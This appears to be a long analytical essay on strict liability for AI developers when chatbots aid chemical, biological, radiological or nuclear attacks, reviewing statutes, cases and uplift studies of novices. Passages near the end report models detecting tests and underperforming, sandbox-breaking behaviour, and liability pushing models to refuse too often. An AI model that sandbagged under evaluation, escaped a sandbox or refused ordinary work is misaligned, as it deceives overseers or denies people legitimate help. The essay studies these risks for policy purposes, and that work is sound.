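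In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson ask how the “born secret” doctrine would apply to AI. In 1979 a magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb compiled from interviews and public material. The government argued that combining this information made it dangerous, and a federal judge, with some misgivings, ordered the magazine not to publish while the case continued. A chatbot also combines scattered facts. Zhang and Henderson think that its answers could be Restricted Data, and that an open model's weights could be too if anyone could extract the information from them.

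They also warn that the Atomic Energy Act may bar states from regulating nuclear information. A developer could use that argument to challenge the nuclear part of a state CBRN statute. Victims could cite *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) in reply, where the US Supreme Court allowed a state-law award of punitive damages over plutonium contamination even though nuclear safety regulation was a federal matter.

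For chemical and biological weapons, the nearest equivalent is section 842(p) of title 18, which can make it a crime to teach someone how to make them. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) recounts that a recipe for a similar bomb was on the internet within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on such lessons, but House and Senate negotiators removed it from three bills, and worries about the First Amendment helped to delay it until 1999. The maximum sentence is 20 years, and companies as well as individuals can commit the offence. But the teacher must either intend the lesson to be used for a federal crime of violence or know that the pupil intends to use it for one. A developer whose filter sometimes fails has no such intent. It is harder to say whether the developer "knows" what a user typed to its chatbot if no employee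 read the conversation.

Section 842(p) borrows a definition of "weapon of mass destruction" that covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but also grenades and homemade bombs. A legislator who reused that definition would extend a narrow exception to most bombings.

These laws justify treating CBRN weapons separately from other harms. But they mostly punish people who intend harm or know of it, so they do not settle whether a careful company should be liable.

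### What is different about the harm

The most familiar argument is that these weapons can do harm on a larger scale, and it is strongest for biological weapons. A contagious disease can spread far from where it was released, and compensation cannot undo the deaths. But the kind of weapon is an imperfect guide to the size of the harm. The fertiliser bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people, whereas the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. The four kinds of CBRN weapon also differ from one another. A nuclear weapon, for example, needs material that no chatbot can supply. According to Zhang and Henderson, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student who designed an atomic bomb on paper in 1976, concluded that governments should guard plutonium better.

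The scale and irreversibility of CBRN harms give a legislature good reason to take the risks seriously, but they support licensing or compulsory testing at least as well as strict liability. For harms that are hard to control or remedy, Arnold recommended placing heavier duties on companies before any harm occurs, so that they look for risks early. Compensation comes after the harm and helps the worst-affected victims least.

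Arnold also pointed out that the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter someone who knows he is breaking the law, and that a small, hostile attacker has little money. Both are true of the man in the station. If only he is liable, the victims in practice bear the loss. But most burglars have no money either, and courts do not make the crowbar's manufacturer pay for what they steal. When an attacker is poor and reckless, that is a reason for someone else to compensate the victims, but that could be the taxpayer. The case for making the developer pay also requires that the developer could have done something about the attack.

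That is why control matters so much to the proposal. In Arnold's view, developers and some deployers have the most control over whether powerful systems fall into the wrong hands. In the findings of its bill on catastrophic harm, the Future of Life Institute similarly describes an activity concentrated in a few companies that profit from it. This reasoning is convincing when a model runs on the developer's own servers. A developer that releases a model's weights has this control only until the release, so its responsibility has to rest on the decision to publish them. And if many companies come to offer models that can give the same help with these weapons, no single developer will control access to that help.

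The argument from control may also apply to others who might have stopped the attack, including the supplier who sold the man his chemical. In the fertiliser suits the sellers owed the victims nothing, so the proposal would make a careful developer pay but not a careful chemical supplier. A supporter could defend this difference on the grounds that the developer had weeks of the man's questions to go on and the supplier had only one order, though an order for a dangerous substance may be a clearer warning than a series of chemistry questions. If control is the reason for strict liability, a legislature should at least consider extending it to suppliers.

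Fairness to strangers is another reason for strict liability, but it applies equally to many victims whom tort law requires to prove negligence. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argues that customers who get hurt can switch to a competitor or demand compensation, which gives the company some reason to protect them even without a lawsuit. The commuter has no such influence, unlike a user whom a chatbot has misdiagnosed. The developer collects the subscription fees while she bears part of the risk, so Weil expects companies to spend too little on protecting people like her. The same is true of a pedestrian, who in most American states still has to prove that the driver was careless, and of most fraud victims.

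In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), which Ramakrishnan cites, an English judge said that anyone who uses a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it does, and that the machine should not be used if it cannot earn enough to cover that damage. Ramakrishnan objects that many useful activities also benefit people who do not pay the provider. If a company has to pay for all the harm an activity does but is paid for only part of the good, it will do too little of it. He thinks liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market. A general-purpose model is especially exposed to this problem because it helps so many people in so many ways.

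His example is a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse far too often, and patients and their families will lose useful advice. This argument is strong for medicines but much weaker for help with a chemical weapon. A few defence scientists and weapons inspectors legitimately need such help, and a developer could check who they are and give them separate access. Almost no other law-abiding user would lose anything useful if the model refused.

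This seems the best reason for singling out CBRN weapons, because it answers the main objection to strict liability rather than only showing how terrible an attack would be. But it applies only to help that is specific to weapons. Factory safety officers ask which chemicals are toxic, and vaccine researchers ask how a virus infects a cell. A developer worried about liability might turn some of them away. How much the public would lose depends on how well filters can tell these people from attackers, who may hide their purpose by asking in small pieces, as the man in the station case did.

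### Four other harms

The contrast with other AI harms is much sharper for some of these reasons than for others:

| Harm | Vast or irreversible | Attacker undeterred and unable to pay | Victims are strangers | Few developers control access | Few legitimate users of the knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN attack | Sometimes vast; deaths are irreversible | Usually | Yes | Yes for the most capable models, if they stay rare | Yes for weapon-specific help; no for general science |
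| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Sometimes vast; much of the damage is repairable | Often; some attackers work for foreign states | Yes | Yes for the most advanced abilities, if they stay rare | No; defenders need the same knowledge |
| Fraud | Large in total, but money is replaceable | Often unable to pay; harder to say whether undeterred | Usually | No; ordinary models are enough | No; it needs only ordinary writing and coding |
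| Defamation | Rarely vast; a correction helps a little | Often there is no attacker, because the model made the error | Often | No | No; many people ask about other people |
| Chatbot-related suicide | Irreversible, usually one death at a time | There is usually no outside attacker | No; the victim is usually the user | No | No; nurses, counsellors and novelists ask too |

Defamation is the easiest harm to distinguish from these weapons. Since 1974, the US Supreme Court has largely ruled out liability without fault for false statements on matters of public concern, so a strict rule would often be unconstitutional. Fraud does enormous damage in total, but it relies on ordinary abilities. Ramakrishnan imagines a model so good at sending email that a criminal can use it to spread malicious software to far more computers. A strict rule would make the developer pay for the damage, which would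 act as a tax on making email easier.

For suicide, Ramakrishnan looks at what the chatbot did. If it encouraged a user to die, or confirmed a delusion that led to the suicide, he finds it plausible that the family should recover damages without proving fault. He then imagines a user who truthfully tells the model that he is a lawyer researching AI liability, gets factual answers, and later uses them to kill himself. Ramakrishnan does not believe that any court would hold the developer strictly liable, or that one should. The type of harm is the same in both cases, so a rule based on harm alone would get one of them wrong. The proposal does rely on harm alone for CBRN weapons, but this causes less injustice because people rarely have innocent reasons for seeking weapon-specific help.

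Cyberattacks on infrastructure are a hard case for a rule limited to CBRN weapons, because most of the reasons for the rule apply to them too. Arnold mentioned both in the same sentence. A long power cut in winter could kill more people than the gas attack in the station. The people who lose their heating are strangers to the developer, and the hacker is no easier to sue or deter than someone who uses a CBRN weapon.

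Hacking differs from these weapons mainly in that defenders want the same knowledge and tools as attackers. Ramakrishnan notes that in April 2026 Anthropic said one of its models had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Hackers can use such flaws to break in, but the software's owners can also fix them. He also quotes the US cybersecurity agency, which reported a general consensus among security experts that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers. As he says, it is an open question whether this will hold for AI.

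Defenders respond more slowly to biological threats than to software flaws. A software company can write a patch and send it to millions of machines in days, whereas a new vaccine takes months at best, and then people have to take it. Spreading dangerous biological knowledge therefore tends to help attackers first. This is a difference of degree, because many hospitals and waterworks run old software that nobody patches, so a newly discovered flaw may remain useful to hackers for years.

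A statute that covered CBRN weapons but not infrastructure would also produce strange results. Suppose a hacker uses a model to take over the controls of a chemical plant and releases gas over the nearby town. The residents suffer the same injuries as victims of a chemical weapons attack. But the strict rule would apply only if they persuaded a judge that the plant had become a chemical weapon, and the developer would argue that the attack was hacking.

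### Broader rules, or none

If the scale of harm is the reason for a stricter rule, the law could use scale itself as the test. The Future of Life Institute's bill does this, and it would cover the town's gas victims if there were enough of them. It also covers significant disruption of critical infrastructure and more than a billion dollars of property damage within a year. This approach fits the argument from scale better than a list of weapons does, but it also has odd results, because the bill adds up the deaths from all of a developer's models over twelve months. If the models caused a hundred separate suicides in a year, the developer could be strictly liable for every one, including the researcher's.

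The Future of Life Institute (2026), which supports the bill, also argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when only the developers have access to the evidence. This problem is as serious for a patient or a defrauded pensioner as it is for the commuter, so it is a reason to help claimants generally, perhaps by letting juries infer negligence from what the model did.

Weil would go further and make liability the main way of governing AI. He argues that legislators must agree on how dangerous AI is before they can write safety rules, that experts are nowhere near agreement, and that liability does not require it. A developer that thinks its model is harmless expects to pay little, and pays more only if it is wrong. This is a serious objection to a CBRN list, because someone has to decide in advance what goes on it, and the list will miss dangers that nobody foresaw. But his argument covers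 harm to third parties in general, and if a legislature applied strict liability to all such harm, developers would have to pay even when a model only helped a fraudster write an email faster.

Weil helped design a narrower bill in Rhode Island. It would make the developer pay when an AI system commits a wrong that its user neither intended nor could have foreseen, such as when an agent told to start a profitable business steals people's identities instead. The bill would not cover the station attack, because the man intended the harm.

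Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, starts from a related worry that AI agents will hire people online to carry out parts of a crime without telling them what the work is for. He proposes corporate governance duties for developers and strict liability offences covering public harm and systemic risks. The offences would be criminal, so they would punish the developer without necessarily compensating anyone. Like the Future of Life Institute's bill, they would not depend on the type of weapon.

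At the other extreme, Ramakrishnan reports that the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng argued in June 2024 that liability should attach to specific products built to meet particular customers' needs, not to the underlying models. This distinction makes sense when a hospital buys a model and builds a diagnostic tool from it, since the hospital chooses the use and can test for it. It does not help the developer in the station case, who built both the model and the chatbot and sold access to the public. It would matter most for open-weight models, because the man might build the product for his own use, and the victims could then sue only him.

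### Does a list of weapons avoid the problem of where to draw the line?

Ramakrishnan considers a compromise close to the CBRN proposal, in which developers are strictly liable only for harm from a model's abnormally dangerous capabilities. He finds it difficult to sort hacking abilities by danger because they have no deep difference in kind and differ only in how likely they are to cause serious harm. He argues that whoever sorts them is therefore in effect asking the negligence question. This problem counts against a statute of this kind as much as against a court's ruling. He also thinks the case for strict liability largely disappears if a developer had a strong justification for releasing a dangerous model, such as defenders' need for it.

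A list of weapons avoids much of this. The court in the station case would ask whether the man released a chemical weapon, which nobody would dispute, and would not have to classify any capability of the model. The legislature would still have to judge risk when it wrote the list, but it would do so once, in public, for every case. Courts similarly put blasting under strict liability, and they do not reconsider whether it belongs there each time a contractor uses dynamite.

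The boundaries of the list are also disputed. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on the car, mailbox and door handle of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Prosecutors charged her under the federal chemical weapons statute, which seemed to cover any toxic chemical used to harm someone. The court rejected that reading because it would have turned an ordinary local assault into a chemical weapons crime. A liability statute would raise similar questions, for example about a poisoner who had asked a chatbot about a household product. These cases are easier to handle than Ramakrishnan's examples because the legislature can limit liability to attacks on the public or to attacks that injure a minimum number of people, though a high minimum would bring back the arbitrary cut-offs of the catastrophic-harm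 bill.

A more serious difficulty is that a rule based on a list of weapons depends on the type of harm, regardless of what help the model gave. Suppose a model teaches a student chemistry as well as the model in Ramakrishnan's wallet theft taught programming. It answers only questions that any teacher would answer, but after two years the student uses what he learned to make a weapon. If he could not have made it without the model, the strict rule applies, and the developer is liable for ordinary chemistry teaching. The legislature could prevent this by limiting the rule to help that was specific to weapons, but a court would then have to decide which answers were specific enough, which would bring back the problem of sorting capabilities.

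Strict liability for CBRN attacks is probably worth having, even if it is occasionally harsh on a developer whose model only taught chemistry. Fraud happens every day, so strict liability for it would constantly add to the cost of offering ordinary help with writing and coding. CBRN attacks are rare, and a developer whose model taught chemistry to millions of people would pay only if one of them carried out such an attack and the teaching had made it possible. That payment could be ruinous, so some developers might still make their models needlessly cautious about chemistry.

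The two sides disagree about Ramakrishnan's point on justified releases because they disagree about what liability is for. He is concerned mainly with incentives, and sees no sense in discouraging a release that does more good than harm. A supporter of the strict rule could answer that a contractor who blasts a tunnel through a hill may have an excellent reason to do it, but still has to pay for the neighbour's broken windows. On that view, the public benefit is a reason to allow the activity, but not a reason to make an injured bystander bear the cost. However, the contractor can pass the cost of the windows on to the tunnel's customers, while a developer that gives its weights away has no customers to charge. The comparison therefore works better for a paid chatbot than for an open model.

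## Does AI help people without training to make such weapons?

The argument for a stricter rule assumes that a model can help someone like the man in the station case do what he could not do alone. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they test this with substitutes, such as exam questions about laboratory problems, written plans, and practical work with harmless materials. Models now score far above specialists on some of the exams. The largest trial in a physical laboratory, which used models from mid-2025, found no clear rise in the number of novices who finished the work. Almost all of this research concerns biology, although the station attack was chemical.

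### Exams for models

The most commonly cited test in this debate is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) (Götting and colleagues, 2025). Each question describes a practical problem from a virology laboratory and lists several statements, and the candidate must pick all the true ones and no false ones. A random guess on a list of five has a 1 in 32 chance of being right. Expert virologists, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up but not ask a colleague or an AI model, got about 22% right. The best model at the time did better than 94% of them, even on questions from their own specialities, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

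Newer models score well above the experts' average. Anthropic sells its most capable model in two forms, Fable for the general public and Mythos, with looser safeguards, for vetted customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, a report on its pre-release tests, gives a VCT score of 58%. The same model scored 81% and 87% on two longer virology planning tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 80% as notable. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier version without safeguards, because refusals would have lowered them. Those scores therefore measure the model's knowledge, which the man in the station could have reached only by getting past the filters.

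Small differences between VCT scores mean little. Anthropic's Opus 5 model at first outscored its Mythos 5 model by 59% to 56%, but after Anthropic updated the software that runs the exam, Mythos 5 led by 59% to 55%. Companies also use different versions of the exam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the 107 of the exam's 279 questions that can be answered without looking at a picture, so its results are not comparable with Anthropic's.

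The VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* treats it as a measure of knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. The VCT also tests the model alone, on questions that experts wrote. A novice would first have to notice that something had gone wrong and describe it well enough to get a useful answer.

Some automated tests may not measure the skill they are meant to measure. In one, a model has to design DNA orders that would get past suppliers' screening. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, but Anthropic intends to drop the test because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work. The automated scoring can pass a design that would fail in a laboratory and reject one that might succeed.

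### Novices with a model beside them

Zhang and colleagues recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments and gave them problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. They answered the exam questions over two months, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one long computer task, with or without models. The models, all from 2025, included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and several of Anthropic's Claude models.

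With AI, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. But that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups, and accuracy itself rose a little over threefold. The gain varied a great deal between tasks:

| Task | Novices with the internet only | Novices with AI as well | Experts without AI |
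| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a similar exam | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| A coding task in biology | 16.7% | 77.8% | No comparison |
| A long virology design problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | No comparison |

Experts still outscored novices with AI on a molecular biology exam, 32.5% to 25.3%. On the long design problem, AI did not help at all. The researchers had given every participant the scientific paper that described the method, and they suspect that participants therefore only had to read the right source, not find it. If so, models help novices partly by finding the right document, and a novice who already has it gains less. This result is shaky, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

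On many tasks the models scored higher alone than novices did when using them. In molecular biology the best model scored 49%, almost twice as much as the novices using models. More than 80% of the novices tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. Even when they were completely sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time. In a laboratory, a confident mistake could waste weeks.

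Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This is limited evidence that the safeguards were easy to get past, because many of the questions look like ordinary biology and some of these participants may never have met a safeguard. The models were also older than Fable, which blocks most biology research tasks.

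The exam results rest on only ten people. Some participants had experience of testing language models, so they may have been better at questioning them than an ordinary person. Everyone knew whether they had AI. The researchers could track calls to the models they supplied, but not what participants did on their own phones. None of these limitations seems likely to explain a fivefold difference on the VCT. But the study only tested answers submitted on a screen, and Zhang and colleagues say the effect in a physical laboratory is still an open question.

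### Written plans

Writing a plan is closer to carrying out an attack than answering exam questions is, because the planner has to order many steps and consider how each could fail. In early 2024, OpenAI and RAND, a policy research organisation, each compared people working on written tasks about biological threats with and without a language model. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit from using the model. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the models tested are several generations old.

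Anthropic found larger gains in 2025 trials in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon with help from its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models. The gains were large enough to contribute to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safety rules. But Zhang and colleagues note that earlier studies of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants. In a group that small, one unusually able person can move the average. Participants in these exercises only write a document, as they did in the trials of virology protocols and catastrophic scenarios that Anthropic ran for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Graders can judge whether the document looks workable, but nobody carries out what it describes.

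Anthropic asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Those who had also tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, rated the new model as equal or worse. They described it as strong on logistics and reliable at reviewing the literature, but its plans were optimistic and understated practical obstacles until somebody challenged it. Some of its figures were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and others were guesses.

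These ratings come from experts. Novices might get more out of the same model because they have more to learn from it, or less because they are less able to tell when it is wrong. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them into their plans. When scientists on Anthropic's staff tried to design a new agent, the model did much of the work, but graders thought the plans only marginally feasible. The scientists said they had needed their own expertise to ask useful questions.

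Language models appeared more helpful in an exercise with a peaceful purpose. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, an outside firm, paired five biologists with people skilled in using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against an engineered disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three did not. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which submissions were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said that they could not have completed the task without the model, but no team worked without it, so the exercise could not test that claim. Every biologist also had PhD-level training. The results are therefore evidence of how much AI helps trained scientists work in a neighbouring field, and someone without training would have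 much more to learn.

Anthropic repeated this kind of exercise for Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, with one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare earths. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Across the two scenarios, 27 of 32 participants said that they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. No submission so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model cannot yet replace the rare specialists needed for a new kind of weapon, but he complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have changed its mind.

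### Eight weeks at the bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether any of this carries over to physical work. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates, access to an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models, but nobody taught them any biology or told them which materials to choose. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

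The study's five tasks together simulated the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The main measure, registered in advance, was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

So few people finished that this comparison is not very informative by itself. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters to AI more than doubling them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Given how hard the work turned out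 to be, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The group with AI also mastered this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

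The researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit was about 86%. This is the best single estimate available for novices doing physical work, but the researchers chose the method after the trial had ended, so it deserves less weight than a result from an analysis registered in advance.

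The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways. Participants did not have to buy equipment or find materials, and they worked on separate, partly simplified tasks without having to combine them into one project. It was harder in other ways, because participants could not ask another person for help or study outside the sessions, and they had only eight weeks, while a determined attacker might spend a year. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

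### Why exams and bench work disagree

Both studies of novices relied heavily on models from the first half of 2025, so better models do not explain the gap between their results. The studies did, however, give novices different work. In an exam question, the problem is already diagnosed and described in technical language, whereas a novice at the bench sees a cloudy liquid or a dead culture and has to work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may also be unable to recognise a wrong answer or think of the next question.

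The DNA assembly task shows how this happens. The models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A specialist using the same model might have spotted these mistakes. Participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the others, but their requests were correct about as often. The AI group did better at all of the 22 steps except the last step of this task.

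Some of the difficulty comes from tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because a video shows what a healthy culture or a steady hand looks like. Models can interpret photographs, but 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded one. Tacit knowledge is not a fixed barrier, though. Hong and colleagues thought cell culture would depend on it heavily, but novices in both groups did much better at that task than expected, and it was also where AI helped most.

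The participants may have used the models badly. Heavier users did no better at cell culture than lighter users. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants' belief that AI was helping them declined, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped. People may get better at questioning a model with practice, in which case the trial understates what a more experienced user could do.

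A trial that counts only completed projects can also miss real help from a model. Suppose a project has three stages, and a novice has a 50% chance of passing each of the first two but only a 10% chance of passing the third. The novice finishes 2.5% of the time. If a model raises the chances at the first two stages to 70% and does nothing for the third, the novice finishes 4.9% of the time, almost twice as often. But in a group of 77 people, this means about four successes instead of two, and a trial of that size could not distinguish the difference from luck. A test of only the first two stages would show the improvement clearly, because the pass rate would rise from 25% to 49%.

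The number of people who finish could also jump even though a newer model's average exam score has barely moved, if the model became good at the one stage where nearly everyone had been failing. So neither a high exam score nor a trial that found little benefit reliably predicts how much the next model will help. Neither result shows how much danger the help adds, or whether a particular attacker needed it.

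### How long a result stays current

Laboratory trials take so long that AI models change before they finish. During the trial by Hong and colleagues, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, which participants could use only for the last four days. The models participants had used for most of the summer were already old when the results appeared in February 2026, and by November Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2. The estimate of 1.4 measures what inexperienced people could do with AI in mid-2025, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the effect of AI today.

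SecureBio, a non-profit biosecurity organisation that helped to create the VCT, combines several biology tests into one index in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* (2026). Scores have risen clearly from one generation of models to the next. Some newer models score below older ones in the same family, but SecureBio says this is because their safeguards refuse more questions. It also says that causing biological harm requires physical work, and it expects the danger to increase gradually, without a single threshold. Current models probably help novices with laboratory work more than the 2025 models did, but how much more is unknown because no one has measured how a higher index score translates into a higher success rate.

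Developers cannot wait for a new eight-week trial before each release, so they judge the risk under uncertainty. OpenAI rates its products for risk, and in July 2025 ChatGPT agent became the first to reach "High" for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI said in the product's system card that it had applied the rating as a precaution and did not have definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help novices, though Fortune (2025) reported that the rating meant it could. A few weeks later, OpenAI also rated GPT-5 "High" as a precaution.

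Other developers acted similarly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. People who quote these ratings often confuse being unable to rule out a danger with having demonstrated it.

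Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological risk covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known weapon that could cause a catastrophe. In the summary at the front of the 5.1 card, Anthropic says the model has this ability. In the detailed section, it says that it is difficult to be fully confident and that it treats the model as having the ability as a precaution. The commuter's lawyer would quote the summary, and the developer's lawyer would quote the detailed section. The threshold also assumes more education than the man in the station had.

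The higher threshold concerns new kinds of weapon, and the worry is that AI could help well-funded teams, rather than novices, develop them. In June 2026 Anthropic said in its card for Mythos 5 that the model fell short of this threshold, but that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. Anthropic considered the smaller Sonnet 5 model's help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons to be limited, though with some uncertainty. Claims about how much AI can help an attacker should therefore specify the model and date.

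The public version of the newest Claude model offers much less help with biology than these tests suggest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations in biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, Opus 5. Fable blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than the previous version, and Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before.

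The UK government's AI Security Institute and other outside groups tested the underlying model before release. Such testing is getting harder because models can increasingly detect it. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 mentioned the possibility of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. A model that underperforms when it detects a test could appear less useful to an attacker than it is. Anthropic noticed that a version of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed for testing still occasionally refused or underperformed on biology questions, but did not think this changed its conclusions.

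### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

There is much less evidence on chemical weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic both put chemical and biological risks in one category, but the weapons-related automated tests in the 5.1 card are all biological. For chemistry, Anthropic relied on a few experts, who disagreed. Two rated the model's help as comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond a textbook or a simple web search. There are too few ratings to tell whether the third expert was right, was too harsh, or asked different questions.

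The biological results do not transfer easily to chemical weapons. A trial in which novices struggle to keep cells alive is weak evidence about people working with chemicals, who face different difficulties. The general lessons may still hold, for instance that novices miss a model's mistakes and that a good plan is easier to produce than a working result. But the station case assumes that a chatbot solved problems that had stopped an untrained man from carrying out a chemical attack, and no experiment on chemical weapons comparable to the one by Hong and colleagues supports or refutes that assumption. It is plausible for the best current models, mostly because they are so capable in chemistry generally.

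The public evidence is even weaker for radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's "Biological and Chemical" rating and Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons do not measure how much a model helps with radiological or nuclear ones. A rule that covers all four kinds of weapon is therefore based on experiments with one kind and a handful of opinions about another. Better public evidence on nuclear weapons will be hard to produce, because a realistic exam on bomb design, and a model's correct answers to it, could be Restricted Data that nobody may publish.

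## Is help to novices a separate kind of risk?

Help to novices can be treated as a separate kind of risk because there may be many more malicious novices than malicious experts. A novice with a chatbot is usually still less dangerous than a trained chemist with the same intentions. Learning to make one of these weapons has traditionally taken years of study and laboratory work. Very few people who finish that training want to kill strangers, and most people who do want to have never started it. A model that explains and troubleshoots like a patient specialist could remove the barrier that the need for training has created.

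Training also gives people careers to lose and colleagues who may notice something odd. That does not stop everyone. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner agrees that advanced AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that enough people would attempt them, and that society cannot now reliably stop them. But she favours a different response from many people who share these concerns.

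### A thousand novices and ten experts

To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 untrained people want to carry out a CBRN attack and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. The expected number of successful attacks is one. If a model raises each person's chance to 1 in 100, the expected number is ten. Suppose ten experts also want to attack, and the model raises each expert's chance from 50% to 60%. Their expected number of successes rises from five to six.

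The model raised each expert's chance of carrying out an attack by 10 percentage points and each novice's by only 0.9. The number of extra attacks is the number of people multiplied by the rise in each person's chance, so the ten experts account for one extra attack and the 1,000 novices for nine. With these rises, more than about 111 novices would add more attacks than the ten experts.

Other assumptions, no less plausible, can reverse the result:

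| Change to the example | Extra attacks by novices | Extra attacks by experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 | 1 |
| Only 50 of the 1,000 novices ever try | 0.45 | 1 |
| The model makes novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed, not ten times | 0.4 | 1 |
| Novices start at 1 in a million, and the model still helps tenfold | 0.009 | 1 |
| Only 1 novice in 200 can get the materials | At most 4 | 1 |
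| There are 100 hostile experts, not ten | 9 | 10 |

Hong and colleagues estimated that models from mid-2025 made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical laboratory task. These gains can compound across tasks. If a project needed five such tasks, and the gain on each was independent of the others, the chance of finishing would rise more than fivefold. A model that seems slightly useful at each step could therefore make a large difference to the whole project, unless the novice gets stuck at a step where it gives no help.

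The table also counts every attack as equally harmful. If an expert's attack typically did more than nine times as much harm as a novice's, the one extra attack by an expert would do more harm than the nine extra attacks by novices.

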